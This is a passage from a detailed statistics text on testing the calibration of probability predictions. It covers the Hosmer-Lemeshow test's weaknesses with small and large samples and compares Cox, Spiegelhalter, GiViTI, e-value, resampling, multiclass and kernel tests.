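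The HL test was even worse at detecting a wrong link, meaning the wrong curve for turning the weighted sum of features into a probability. Across five such errors, it rejected the model 2% to 17% of the time with 100 cases and 22% to 30% of the time with 500. The curves differ mainly near 0 and 1, where there were few cases.

More recent simulations have produced similar results. Ebrahim found that with 2,000 cases the test detected a pronounced curve 99.8% of the time but a slight one only 10.8% of the time. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) rates the HL test as mediocre. The test's false alarm rate stays near 5%, but several other tests have more power, especially against subtle errors.

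Power changes quickly with sample size. If the observed frequencies in the previous section's table of five equal groups were the true risks, the HL test would reject on new data roughly this often:

| New patients | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 200 | 14% |
| 500 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 79% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

An evaluator can do this calculation before collecting data, starting from the smallest error that would change a decision. If the available sample gives a power of 14%, a non-significant result provides almost no information about calibration.

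### Errors that cancel at the same predicted risk

In the 1997 simulations, adding more cases did little to help the test detect another kind of error. The true risk depended on x and on a yes/no feature, such as sex, that was present in half the cases. At x = −3, everyone had a risk of 10%. At x = 3, the risk was 20% without the feature and, in the most extreme version, 90% with it. Hosmer and colleagues fitted a model that used x alone, leaving out both the feature and its interaction with x (how the feature changes the effect of x).

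In the four versions of this experiment, the test with equal-size groups rejected the model between 3.0% and 6.8% of the time, about as often as it rejects a correct model. Increasing the sample from 100 cases to 500 made almost no difference. None of the other eight tests rejected the model more than 11.2% of the time.

This happens because the errors cancel among people with the same predicted risk. At x = 3, the best prediction for a model that uses only x is 55%, the average of 20% and 90%. About 55% of the people who get that prediction have the event. A logistic curve fitted to such data stays within about four percentage points of the average risk at every x, so the model is nearly calibrated, even though its predictions at the top of the range differ from each person's true risk by about 35 points.

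So the HL test fails here as a test of the model, though it still works well for checking calibration. Anyone who needs accurate risks for men and women separately has to check calibration within each group. With 500 cases, the tenth with the highest predictions would contain about 25 people without the feature. The model would predict about 14 events among them, but about five would occur.

This cancellation doesn't always occur. When Hosmer and colleagues spread x from −6 to 6 instead, power rose to around 40% in the most extreme version, even with 100 cases. The average risk then follows a shape that a logistic curve can't match, so the model is miscalibrated. In other simulations, *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* found that McCullagh's test detected a pronounced omitted interaction more than 70% of the time with only 200 cases.

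In the 1997 article, Hosmer and Lemeshow advised using their test to confirm the results of other tests, not on its own. They recommended Stukel's test, which checks the shape of the curve, together with either a corrected version of Pearson's test or the sum of squared prediction errors. For the births model, the p-values were 0.102 for Pearson's test, 0.071 for the sum of squares and 0.036 for Stukel's test, compared with 0.127 for the HL test in Stata. They took these results as a sign of poor fit. Adding interactions between age and weight and between smoking and weight raised the p-values above 0.15, although they warned that this may be overfitting.

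### Too many cases

With a very large sample, the problem is the opposite, because even slight miscalibration can produce a tiny p-value. Multiplying every count in the five-group table by ten leaves the ECE at 0.032 but raises the HL statistic to 61.6, which on new data gives a p-value of about six in a trillion. The predictions are no worse than before, but there is far more evidence that they are not perfectly calibrated.

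Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, simulated intensive care patients whose mortality differed from the predictions by only 0.4%. The HL test rejected in 10% of samples of 5,000 patients, 34% of samples of 10,000 and every sample of 50,000. When the predictions were exactly right, the rejection rate did not depend on sample size.

Strictly speaking, the test is correct to reject. Its null hypothesis is perfect calibration, which no real model has, so with a large enough sample it will reject any model. But users want to know whether the errors are big enough to matter, and a rejection alone doesn't show that. Statisticians have proposed three ways to address this problem.

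**More groups.** Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow, in a 2013 article in *Statistics in Medicine*, suggest weakening the test as the sample grows. Lemeshow (2018), in *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, gives their rule for samples between 1,000 and 25,000. With n cases and m events, the number of groups is

g = 2 + 8 × (n/1000)²,

but never more than m/2 or (n − m)/2, and never fewer than ten. Up to 1,000 cases, the rule is to use ten groups. It gives 34 groups for 2,000 cases and 130 for 4,000, provided that neither outcome is too rare.

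Extra groups weaken the test because each one adds chance variation. Miscalibration raises the average HL statistic by an amount proportional to n, and the statistic's chance variation has a standard deviation of about √(2g). If the errors vary smoothly along the scale, splitting the groups leaves the increase from miscalibration almost unchanged but raises the standard deviation. For the increase and the standard deviation to grow at the same rate, g must grow with the square of n, as it does in the rule.

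The enlarged five-group table has 10,000 patients, so the rule gives 802 groups of 12 or 13 patients each. The test's power to detect the 3.2-point error falls from almost 100% to about 45%, close to what it was with 1,000 patients and five groups. That makes results from different sample sizes more comparable, but the test then misses the error about half the time.

The number of groups grows with the square of the sample size, which also limits the method. The average group has about 125,000/n cases, which falls to five when n reaches 25,000, and Lemeshow gives five per group as the minimum. In larger samples, the ceiling of m/2 restricts the number of groups, and the test becomes too powerful again.

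The method has problems below 25,000 too. Yu, Xu and Zhu report that it performs poorly for some models (*A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, 2017). The number of groups also depends on how common the event is. Connelly and Lalonde calculate that 10,000 cases call for 802 groups if 4,000 of the cases are events, but only 250 groups if 500 are (*Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*).

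For very large data sets, Lemeshow has begun to repeat the test with many numbers of groups. For a model fitted to 37,913 intensive care patients, the p-values for 28 group counts between 10 and 1,000 ranged from 0.058 to 0.83. For 4,212 validation patients, one of 15 group counts gave a p-value below 0.05 (0.021 with 50 groups). One low p-value in 15 is unremarkable, and the full set is much more informative than any one of them.

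**Repeated subsamples.** Another option is to run the test on many smaller samples from a large data set. Lemeshow describes a simulation study with Bartley, Pennell and Phillips that led to a rule for data sets of at least 100,000 cases. The rule is to draw 100 subsets of 5,000 cases and conclude that the model fits badly if the HL test is significant in more than ten of them.

About five of the 100 tests should be significant by chance alone. The simulations often produced more than five even when the model was correct, but seldom more than ten. With subsets smaller than 5,000, the method missed badly wrong models. When the full data set had fewer than 100,000 cases, it rejected correct models too often, probably because the subsets overlapped. Drawing 100 subsets of 5,000 from a data set of 50,000 uses each case ten times on average, so the same chance deviation can appear in many subsets.

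Connelly and Lalonde tried something similar on 1,118,829 customers of a retailer, predicting who would buy again. In 1,000 samples of 1,000 customers, the test rejected the model 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because such small samples would miss many errors. With samples of 25,000 and thousands of groups, the median p-value was 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that a correct model should give. They describe both sets of p-values as close to expected, which is hard to accept for the larger samples.

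**Acceptable instead of perfect fit.** Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020) change the question. Their null hypothesis is that the model's errors are no larger than some tolerance. They measure the errors with a quantity ε that, unlike the HL statistic, doesn't grow with the sample:

ε² = Σₘ wₘ gapₘ² / (pₘ(1 − pₘ)).

This is the HL formula without the factor N and with the true gaps in place of the observed ones. Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on "Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models"*, calculate the estimate by subtracting the degrees of freedom from the HL statistic, dividing by the number of cases and taking the square root, with a negative difference counted as zero. For the enlarged five-group table, the estimate is √((61.6 − 5)/10,000), or 0.075.

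The suggested tolerance, ε₀, is the value of ε for a model that would just reach a p-value of 0.05 in a sample of one million. With ten groups and new data, it is √((18.31 − 10)/1,000,000), or about 0.003. The average gap can't exceed half of ε, by the same algebra that limits the ECE for a given HL statistic. This makes the tolerance extremely strict, since a model counts as "acceptable" only if its average gap is at most about 0.14 percentage points.

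The default tolerance therefore changes almost nothing until a sample has hundreds of thousands of cases. In Ebrahim's simulations, the modified test detected a slight curve in 17.0% of samples of 5,000, and the ordinary test detected it in 17.2%. For the enlarged five-group table, both tests overwhelmingly reject the model.

A user with a decision in mind can set a more meaningful tolerance. If errors of two percentage points at a risk of 20% wouldn't matter, ε₀ could be 0.02/√(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.05. The enlarged table then gives a p-value of about 0.006, which is good evidence that the errors exceed even this tolerance. If the test does not reject, the errors may still be too large, especially in a small sample. To show that they are acceptable, the user needs a confidence interval for ε that lies wholly below the tolerance.

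Liu and Fernández extended the modified test to outcomes with three to five ordered classes, and their results look very different from Ebrahim's. For models with small errors, the ordinary test's rejection rate rose from about 3% with 25,000 cases to between 52% and 72% with a million. The modified test never rejected in any setting. A mistake in the formula is a more likely explanation than their suggestion that the modified test is more conservative for ordered outcomes. The p-value comes from a shifted chi-square distribution. The shift should be ε₀² × n, which is what the program code in *Modified Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Large Samples* computes, but Liu and Fernández print ε₀ × n. With three classes and 25,000 cases, ε₀² × n gives a shift of 0.26, so the modified test should reject nearly as often as the ordinary one, while ε₀ × n gives a shift of 81, which makes rejection practically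 impossible.

A large sample doesn't explain every significant result. In *Development and internal validation of a prediction model*, a study of kidney injury in patients with sepsis, the model had an HL p-value of 0.106 on its training data and 0.002 on its validation data. The study cites the test's sensitivity to sample size and grouping, but describes its cohort as moderate in size. An overfitted model would also pass on its training data and fail on other data.

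### Models with many coefficients

The HL test can also be too lenient when a model has many coefficients and many cases share the same predictor values. Cases often share values when the predictors are yes/no answers or broad categories, or when an experiment repeats each setting several times.

Surjanovic and Loughin (2024), in *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test in large models*, show that when cases share identical or nearly identical predictor values, the test's false alarm rate falls below 5% as the model grows, and power falls with it. Their 2021 preprint of the study describes simulations with 500 cases, models with 2 to 25 coefficients, and 10,000 data sets per setting. When the cases came in sets of five or ten with identical values, the false alarm rate fell steadily as they added coefficients, and it fell faster with sets of ten. It did not decline this way when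 every case had its own predictor values. Nearly identical values also caused the decline, and running the test with 26 groups instead of ten did not prevent it.

This happens because 50 sets of ten identical cases give the model only 50 event frequencies to match. A model with 25 coefficients can fit about half of the chance variation in those frequencies, so its expected counts follow the observed ones too closely and the HL statistic comes out too small. With 500 different combinations of predictor values, the same model fits only about a twentieth of the chance variation.

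Surjanovic and colleagues' generalized HL test corrects for this. It calculates how much the difference between observed and expected events in each group should vary after fitting, and how these differences are related across groups. In the simulations, the average of its test statistic stayed close to the correct value. But in very large models, the test can have the opposite problem and reject too often.

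For tests with ten groups, Surjanovic and Loughin therefore advise distrusting the ordinary test when the number of cases is at least about five times the number of distinct combinations of predictor values. The generalized test is then suitable if the number of coefficients is at most a twentieth of the number of cases and at most half the number of distinct combinations. For a larger model on a small sample, they suggest running both tests. The ordinary test may understate the lack of fit and the generalized test may overstate it, so agreement between them is more convincing than either result alone.

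Penalized regression causes a different problem. It shrinks the coefficients towards zero to reduce overfitting, which pulls the predictions towards the average. This breaks one of the two conditions behind the g − 2 rule, that the fitted errors add up to zero when multiplied by the log-odds. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) proposes a corrected test for such models. With ten groups, its power was about two and a half percentage points lower than that of the ordinary test on an unpenalized model, a relative loss of 13%. Both problems arise from testing a model on the data used to fit it, so external validation on independent cases avoids them.

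### Published models put to the test again

Simulations can show that a test may miss errors, but not how often that happens in practice. Yang and Yang tried to measure this by going back to published papers that had used the HL test to validate a logistic regression.

Most of their effort went into getting the data. They examined 88 papers, 64 of which had a statement about data availability. Forty-three told readers to contact the researchers, who never replied for 33 of the papers and supplied usable data for two. Another 15 said the data were already available, but only five had usable data available. That left nine models from seven papers.

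Yang and Yang reproduced the coefficients fairly closely, but not the HL p-values. One model's p-value went from 0.130 as published to 0.970 when recalculated, and another's went from 0.962 to 0.462. Eight of the nine models still passed the test with ten groups. The ninth, from a paper by Kibi and colleagues, failed with a p-value below one in a billion, although the paper had treated it as a good fit.

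They then asked whether the published models had left out useful information. For four papers, by Campos, Zhu, Peterer and Kibi and their colleagues, they built an improved model by adding variables from the same data or dividing existing ones more finely. A standard test then compared each pair of models:

| Paper | HL p-value of the published model | Change to the model | p-value for the improvement |
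|---|---|---|---|
| Campos | 0.442 | three more variables | 0.0007 |
| Zhu (men) | 0.970 | four more variables | 0.0015 |
| Peterer | 0.600 or 0.640, for two outcomes | injury severity in three categories instead of two | 0.0001 |
| Kibi | below 0.000000001 | finer age groups, and education | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |

Yang and Yang conclude that the HL test failed to detect the inadequacy of all four models. But the test strongly rejected the Kibi model when they ran it themselves, so that model should not count. The p-values for the Campos and Zhu models are also too small, because a computer search chose the extra variables to improve the fit to the same data. For Zhu's model of women, the same search found nothing to add.

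Finding a better model also doesn't prove that the old one was miscalibrated. Leaving out a useful variable makes predictions less specific, but they can still match the observed frequencies, as in the simulations with the missing yes/no feature. The re-analysis does show that a model can pass the HL test even if it omits useful predictors that its builders had in their data.

In one of the seven papers, Gebeyehu and colleagues used the HL test to select variables. They fitted a separate model for each candidate and kept the candidates whose models passed. Yang and Yang replaced the outcomes with random ones unrelated to any of the variables. In about 98% of runs, every variable passed. This happened because a model with a useless variable predicts roughly the overall event rate for everyone, and a constant prediction at that rate is perfectly calibrated.

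In a second experiment, they created an outcome that depended on one variable and on a curved function of that variable. The HL test rejected the model with the variable alone in about 95% of runs, although the variable was a real cause of the outcome. The model did lack the curved term, but Gebeyehu's procedure would have discarded the variable it already included.

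## Other tests of calibration

The HL test adds up evidence from all its groups, so a steady trend in the errors has to be large relative to the combined chance variation of the groups to be detected. A test designed to detect one pattern can do so with fewer cases, but it will miss other patterns. Some of the tests below also don't use groups, and some work with any number of classes.

### Cox's intercept and slope

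The intercept and slope that medical statisticians use for "weak" calibration come from a method that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. It fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p),

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The null hypothesis is that a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves every prediction as it is.

1. Convert each prediction to log-odds.
2. Fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on those log-odds. This gives the intercept a and the slope b.
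3. Compute the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the observed outcomes, once with the fitted line and once with the original predictions.
4. Double the difference and compare it with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

For the earlier table of five groups of 200 new cases, the fit gives a = −0.08 and b = 0.83:

| Prediction | Observed frequency | Frequency on the fitted line |
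|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The slope of 0.83 shows that the predictions are too extreme. A slope above 1 would mean that they are too close to the middle.

Since logit(0.5) is zero, the intercept a is the log-odds of the event among cases with a prediction of 0.5, and −0.08 corresponds to a frequency of 48%. The predictions are correct on average despite the negative intercept, because the table has 360 expected events and 360 observed ones. Fixing the slope at 1 and fitting only the intercept checks the average, and gives 0 here. An intercept of 0.5 in that version would mean that the odds are 1.65 times as high as predicted, so a predicted risk of 20% should be about 29%.

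Cox's test gives a statistic of 5.26 for the table and a p-value of 0.07, compared with 0.29 for the HL test on the same data. Its p-value is lower because nearly all the miscalibration follows the line it fits, and because it uses two degrees of freedom where the HL test uses five. An analyst who had planned to test only the slope would have had one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.02, but choosing that version after seeing the results would be cheating.

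The test cannot detect miscalibration on the data used to fit a logistic regression because, as Ebrahim explains, maximum likelihood fitting makes the intercept exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1 there. It therefore had zero power in Ebrahim's simulations, which checked models on the data used to fit them, but that result does not apply to external validation. The test also cannot use predictions of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. For class 1 of the 30 cases, one would have to drop or alter five predictions.

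Curved errors can also escape the test. Suppose a model gives three predictions equally often:

| Prediction | True frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The gaps average zero and show no trend, so the best-fitting line has a = 0 and b = 1. The ECE is still 0.067, but Cox's test could not detect this miscalibration even with unlimited data.

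### Spiegelhalter's z-test

If a prediction p is right, the expected squared error for that case is p(1 − p). A set of predictions therefore implies its own Brier score. In 1986 David Spiegelhalter turned the difference between the actual and the implied score into a test, whose null hypothesis is the yes/no definition of calibration. One divides the difference by its standard deviation under that hypothesis, which simplifies to

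Z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²),

and compares Z with a standard normal distribution.

The five-group table has an implied Brier score of 0.184 and an actual score of 0.197, which gives a Z of 2.12 and a p-value of 0.03. A positive Z means the predictions are too extreme, and a negative Z means they are too cautious. The test also works with predictions of 0 and 1. For class 1 of the 30 cases, the implied score is 0.151, the actual score is 0.243 and Z is 2.79. The p-value of 0.005 is only approximate with so few cases.

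The weight 1 − 2p is what limits the test. It is zero at p = 0.5, and its sign differs between the two halves of the scale. A little algebra turns the numerator into

Σ (confidence − correct) × (2 × confidence − 1),

where "correct" is 1 if the more probable answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The test therefore looks for overconfidence or underconfidence, and errors can cancel just as they do in confidence ECE. In the earlier hospital example, where the model overstated every risk by ten percentage points, Z averages zero however many patients there are. Cox's line would have an intercept of −0.49. Spiegelhalter's test also misses the three-prediction example above, since the outer gaps cancel and the middle one has no weight.

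In Ebrahim's simulations, the test had no power against the slight errors, even with 5,000 cases. It detected a pronounced curve 78.5% of the time with 1,000 cases, but it had almost no power against a pronounced interaction until the sample reached 5,000. Again, a likely reason is that the test was run on the data used to fit the model. Over most of the scale, 1 − 2p is close to a straight line in the log-odds, so the two conditions behind the g − 2 rule also keep the numerator small unless the model is badly wrong.

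### The GiViTI calibration belt

GiViTI is an Italian network of intensive care units. Its statisticians, Nattino, Finazzi and Bertolini, extended Cox's line to a curve by adding powers of the log-odds g = logit(p):

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b₁g + b₂g² + … + bₘgᵐ.

The null hypothesis is that b₁ = 1 and all the other coefficients are 0.

1. Start with a straight line.
2. Add the next power and test whether it improves the fit significantly.
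3. Stop at the first power that doesn't.
4. Compare the log-likelihood of the final curve with that of the original predictions.
5. Draw a confidence band around the curve. This is the calibration belt.

The test uses the data to choose the number of powers, which makes the statistic larger than it would be if that number were fixed in advance. An ordinary chi-square p-value would therefore be too small, so Nattino and colleagues derived the statistic's correct distribution.

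In the three-prediction example, a curve with a squared term passes through all three points. If each prediction has 200 cases and the observed frequencies equal the true ones, adding that term improves the statistic by about 14, above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level. For the five-group table, no curve can improve the statistic by more than 0.7 over the straight line, so the procedure would stop at Cox's line.

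The belt shows where on the scale a model's predictions are too high or too low, which an HL p-value does not. In one external validation that Ebrahim reproduces, the 95% belt lay above the diagonal for predicted risks of death under 0.13 and below it for risks over 0.42, so the model understated low risks and overstated high ones. The evidence was inconclusive for risks between those values.

The method has one version for the data used to fit the model and another for external data, and users need to choose the right one. The version for fitting data has to start from the squared term, because the straight line fits those data perfectly by construction. When Ebrahim applied the external version to fitting data, it rejected correct models only 0.05% of the time with 1,000 cases, and its power against slight errors stayed below 1%. Users of the R package givitiR choose the version with the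 setting "devel".

A smooth curve can miss an abrupt error, such as a jump in the true frequency over a narrow range of predictions. A calibration belt may contain the whole diagonal only because the belt is wide.

### A bet against the model

Henzi and colleagues replace the p-value with an e-value, which is the return on a bet against calibration. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 30%, and a sceptic who thinks the true risk is 40% stakes €1. If the event happens, the stake becomes €1.33 (0.4/0.3). If it doesn't, the stake becomes €0.86 (0.6/0.7).

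If the model is right, the average return on a €1 stake is 0.3 × €1.33 + 0.7 × €0.86 = €1, so the sceptic can't expect to profit. If the sceptic is right, the average return is €1.05, and staking the whole sum again on each new case would typically turn €1 into €20 after about 130 cases.

A large fortune is evidence against the model because it would be unlikely if the model were calibrated. Under calibration, an e-value is non-negative and averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. We can therefore reject calibration at the 5% level when the e-value is at least 20. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid but conservative p-value.

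The sceptic needs an alternative to each prediction and must choose it without seeing the outcome. The test does this by splitting the sample:

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, fit an isotonic regression, the rising step function used in recalibration. Pull its steps slightly away from 0 and 1, so that a single surprise can't bankrupt the sceptic.
3. Use the fitted function to get an alternative probability q for each case in the second half.
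4. Multiply together the returns on all those cases: q/p for each event and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for each non-event.
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

The null hypothesis is the same as for the HL test, but there are no groups to choose. Henzi and colleagues prove that an ideal version would eventually detect any kind of miscalibration, even if the true frequencies don't rise steadily with the predictions. The proof does not cover the version used in practice, because the ideal version averages over every possible ordering of the cases, which is infeasible even for 30 cases (about 3 × 10³² orderings).

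E-values are also easy to combine. If two independent studies of the same model give e-values of 4 and 6, the combined e-value is their product, 24. This is large enough to reject calibration, although neither e-value is on its own.

The e-value test has less power than the HL test. Henzi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of four sample sizes from 1,024 to 8,192. When the predictions were right, the e-value test rejected 0% to 1.0% of the time and the HL test 4.5% to 6.2%. When the predictions were wrong, the e-value test also rejected less often than the HL test. A version that used the true probabilities as its alternatives had nearly as much power as the HL test, so much of the loss of power comes from having to estimate them. Henzi and colleagues consider the test reliable for slight curvature in samples above 2,000. Ebrahim used an even slighter curve with 1,000 cases, and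 the e-value was below 1 about 95% of the time, which means the sceptic usually lost money even though the model was wrong.

### Credit card defaults in Taiwan

Henzi and colleagues compared the two tests on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, 22% of whom defaulted in 2005. They fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 customers, used another 12,000 for recalibration and tested the predictions on the remaining 6,000. For the HL test, they tried five ways of forming groups with every number of groups from 5 to 20, which makes 80 p-values for each set of predictions:

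| Predictions | E-value | Range of HL p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7 × 10²⁸ | all 0.00 |
| After isotonic recalibration | 20.04 | 0.00 to 0.91 |
| After averaging 100 isotonic recalibrations | 6.14 | 0.00 to 0.53 |

Both tests reject the original model whatever the settings. For the recalibrated predictions, a researcher could get almost any HL result by choosing the groups. Henzi and colleagues call all 80 choices reasonable and write that about half of them lead to rejection. Their detailed results for the simple isotonic version show fewer rejections, and most of them have one cause:

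| Grouping rule | HL p-values | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-size, boundary cases in the lower group | 0.15 to 0.86 | 0 of 16 |
| Equal-size, boundary cases in the upper group | 0.28 to 0.91 | 0 of 16 |
| Equal-size, tied cases sorted with non-events first | 0.01 to 0.38 | 3 of 16 |
| Equal-size, tied cases sorted with events first | all 0.00 | 16 of 16 |
| Equal-width | 0.00 to 0.77 | 5 of 16 |

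Isotonic recalibration gives many customers the same prediction, so sorting ties by outcome distorts the HL test as much here as it did with the beetle data. The test never rejects under the two equal-size rules that keep ties together, but it rejects in 5 of 16 cases with equal-width groups, which also keep ties together. The HL test is therefore unstable even without the sorting mistake, though less so than this example suggests.

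The e-value test only partly avoids this problem. Its result depends on the random splits, and even with 10,000 splits the e-value for the simple isotonic version varied from about 16 to 27 between runs. That range includes the threshold of 20, so whether the test rejected could depend on the random seed. The evidence hardly changed, and reporting the e-value shows this better than reporting only whether the test rejected.

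### About thirty tests compared

The widest recent comparison is Ebrahim's master's thesis from August 2026, which covers about 30 tests for logistic regression. Samples ranged from 200 to 5,000 cases, with 10,000 simulated data sets per setting. Some of the fitted models were correct. Others left out a curve or an interaction, each in a slight and a pronounced version. Five tests combined a false alarm rate near 5% with relatively high power:

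- McCullagh's test and the Osius-Rojek test use Pearson's statistic on individual cases. They compare it with its proper mean and variance instead of with a chi-square distribution, which avoids the error that makes the ordinary Pearson test unusable.
- The le Cessie-van Houwelingen test checks whether cases with similar features have errors in the same direction.
- The Stute-Zhu test sorts the cases by predicted risk and adds up the errors one by one. A running total that strays too far from zero is evidence of a poor fit.
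- The internal version of the GiViTI test also did well.

With 2,000 cases, McCullagh's test detected the slight curve 20.0% of the time, the GiViTI test 16.3% and the HL test 10.8%. For the slight interaction, the GiViTI test's detection rate was 14.1% and the HL test's was 7.5%. All of these tests would usually miss such errors, though errors this small may not matter to users.

An F-test based on the deviance, another measure of lack of fit, rejected nearly every correct model. Another test, BAGofT, uses one half of the data to look for regions where the model fits badly and the other half to test them. With a single split, its rejection rate for the slight interaction fell from 11.1% with 200 cases to 6.3% with 2,000. Ebrahim treats this as a loss of power with more data. But the test also rejected correct models up to 11.2% of the time with 200 cases, so many of the early rejections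 may have been false alarms that disappeared in larger samples.

The thesis is a guide to checking a logistic regression on the data used to fit it. Its results can't be used to rank tests for external validation, where Cox's and Spiegelhalter's tests work as intended. Its second line of evidence, from the low birth weight data, is weaker. Ebrahim assumed that the model with two added interactions was the true one, and so expected the tests' p-values to rise when the interactions were added. But nobody knows the true model for those births, and Hosmer and colleagues had warned that the interactions may be overfitting, so a fall in a test's p-value may not indicate a fault in the test.

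Ebrahim recommends combining several good tests with a calibration plot. Running several tests raises the chance that at least one rejects a correct model, so an analyst should name the main test in advance.

### Turning any measure into a test

All the tests so far are for yes/no events. A method that Vaicenavicius and colleagues proposed in 2019 works for any number of classes and any measure of calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues describe it as follows:

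1. Compute the chosen measure, such as class-wise ECE, on the real outcomes.
2. Keep all the predictions, but draw a new class for each case at random from its own predicted probabilities. A case with the prediction (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) gets class 3 half the time.
3. Compute the measure again with the new classes and the same bins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 1,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the real one.

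The classes are simulated as if the model were perfectly calibrated. The average of the simulated ECE values is therefore the noise floor, and their spread shows how far above it the ECE can rise by chance. Any ECE can be used this way to test calibration, without a formula for its distribution.

The 30 cases have a class-wise ECE of 0.179. Silva Filho and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, and about 16 gave a higher value, so the p-value is about 0.016. With 1,000 simulations, this p-value has a standard error of about 0.004. Adding 1 to both the count of higher values and the number of simulations is sensible because it prevents a p-value of exactly zero.

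A simpler check, which can be done by hand, compares the sum of the classifier's confidences with the number of answers it got right. The confidences add up to 18.5, so it should get about 18 or 19 right, but it got 13. If its confidences were correct, it would get 13 or fewer right about 2.5% of the time.

Since the test draws the new classes from the whole list of probabilities, its null hypothesis is full-vector calibration. But it can only find errors that affect the chosen measure. The earlier model with six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would pass if the measure were confidence ECE or class-wise ECE, even with a million cases.

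The choice of measure can also change the p-value greatly. Log-loss, for example, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. In two of the 30 cases, that probability was zero, so the log-loss is infinite. No simulated data set can match it, because a class with probability zero is never drawn. The p-value therefore falls from about 0.016 to the minimum that the number of draws allows.

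An underconfident model gets a lower (better) log-loss or Brier score than its own predictions imply, so step 5 would miss the underconfidence. Counting extreme values in both directions can detect it. For yes/no events and the Brier score, this two-sided test is almost the same as Spiegelhalter's test, which calculates the mean and variance with a formula instead of estimating them by simulation.

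Resampling is especially useful in small samples. It can replace the chi-square approximation for an HL statistic when expected counts are low, as they are in the five groups for the 30 cases. If the test cases were also used to fit the model, the model must be refitted to each simulated data set before step 3, because the real predictions also came from a model fitted to the outcomes used to test it.

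This procedure differs from the ordinary bootstrap, which keeps each case's real outcome. Lane uses the name "consistency resampling" for an intermediate method that resamples the predictions and draws outcomes from an estimated calibration curve. Using the diagonal as that curve gives a test of calibration, while using a curve fitted to the data shows the uncertainty of the measured error.

### A slope and a shift for every class

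Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, extend Cox's line to c classes. They choose one class as the baseline and compare every other class j with it:

ln(gⱼ/g_c) = ln δⱼ + γⱼ × ln(xⱼ/x_c).

Here x is the predicted probability, g is the corrected one, and c marks the baseline class. Each class has its own shift δ and slope γ. The null hypothesis is that all the shifts and slopes equal 1. The test fits them by maximum likelihood, doubles the gain in log-likelihood over the original predictions, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 2(c − 1) degrees of freedom. With two classes, it is Cox's test.

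In simulations with ten classes, 400 to 5,000 cases and a shift in a single class, power rose with the sample size and with the size of the shift. The more interesting results come from a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 93% accuracy. Vennos and colleagues fitted several recalibration methods to 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others:

| Method | Confidence ECE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
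| No recalibration | 0.035 | below 0.001 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| Log-odds recalibration with the fitted δ and γ | 0.021 | 0.133 |
| Binning | 0.025 | 0.337 |

The slopes on the 8,000 images were between 0.62 and 0.73, so the network was overconfident for every class. Temperature scaling corrected the overconfidence and achieved as low an ECE as any method, but the test still rejected it. Vennos and colleagues trace the rejection to miscalibration for cats and dogs, which confidence ECE doesn't detect. Those two classes need shifts that a single temperature can't provide.

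The p-values don't establish that the other methods produced calibrated predictions, though Vennos and colleagues draw that conclusion. The test detects only shifts and slopes, which vector scaling and log-odds recalibration are designed to remove, so it is an easy test for both methods.

A second example used a random forest, a model that averages the votes of many decision trees, to sort people into seven weight categories. Its slopes ranged from 1.7 to 4.7, so its predicted probabilities were much too moderate. On 132 held-out people, the p-value was 0.014 before log-odds recalibration and 0.167 after. The test had 12 degrees of freedom and only about 19 people per category, so the second p-value is weak evidence for or against good calibration.

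The test does not detect the miscalibration of the six-orderings model. The model's errors cancel in every shift and every slope, whichever class is the baseline, so the best fit leaves all the predictions unchanged. For other miscalibrated models, the choice of baseline can change the result, although Vennos and colleagues found the effect to be very small. Predictions of exactly zero are again a problem because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

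Vennos and colleagues' approach is new because it combines a test for many classes with estimates that show which classes have wrong probabilities and how to correct them. They describe it as the first fully worked-out test of whether predictions are calibrated, but the resampling test and the multinomial HL test are both older.

### Kernel tests of the whole vector

For a direct test of full-vector calibration, Silva Filho and colleagues refer readers to Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, whose *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* appeared in 2019. Their tests compare pairs of cases. For each case, let the error vector be the outcome, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, minus the prediction. In the simplest version, the test works like this:

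1. For each pair of cases, multiply the two error vectors class by class and add up the products.
2. Multiply the sum by a weight, called a kernel, that is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as the predictions move apart.
3. Average the results over all pairs.

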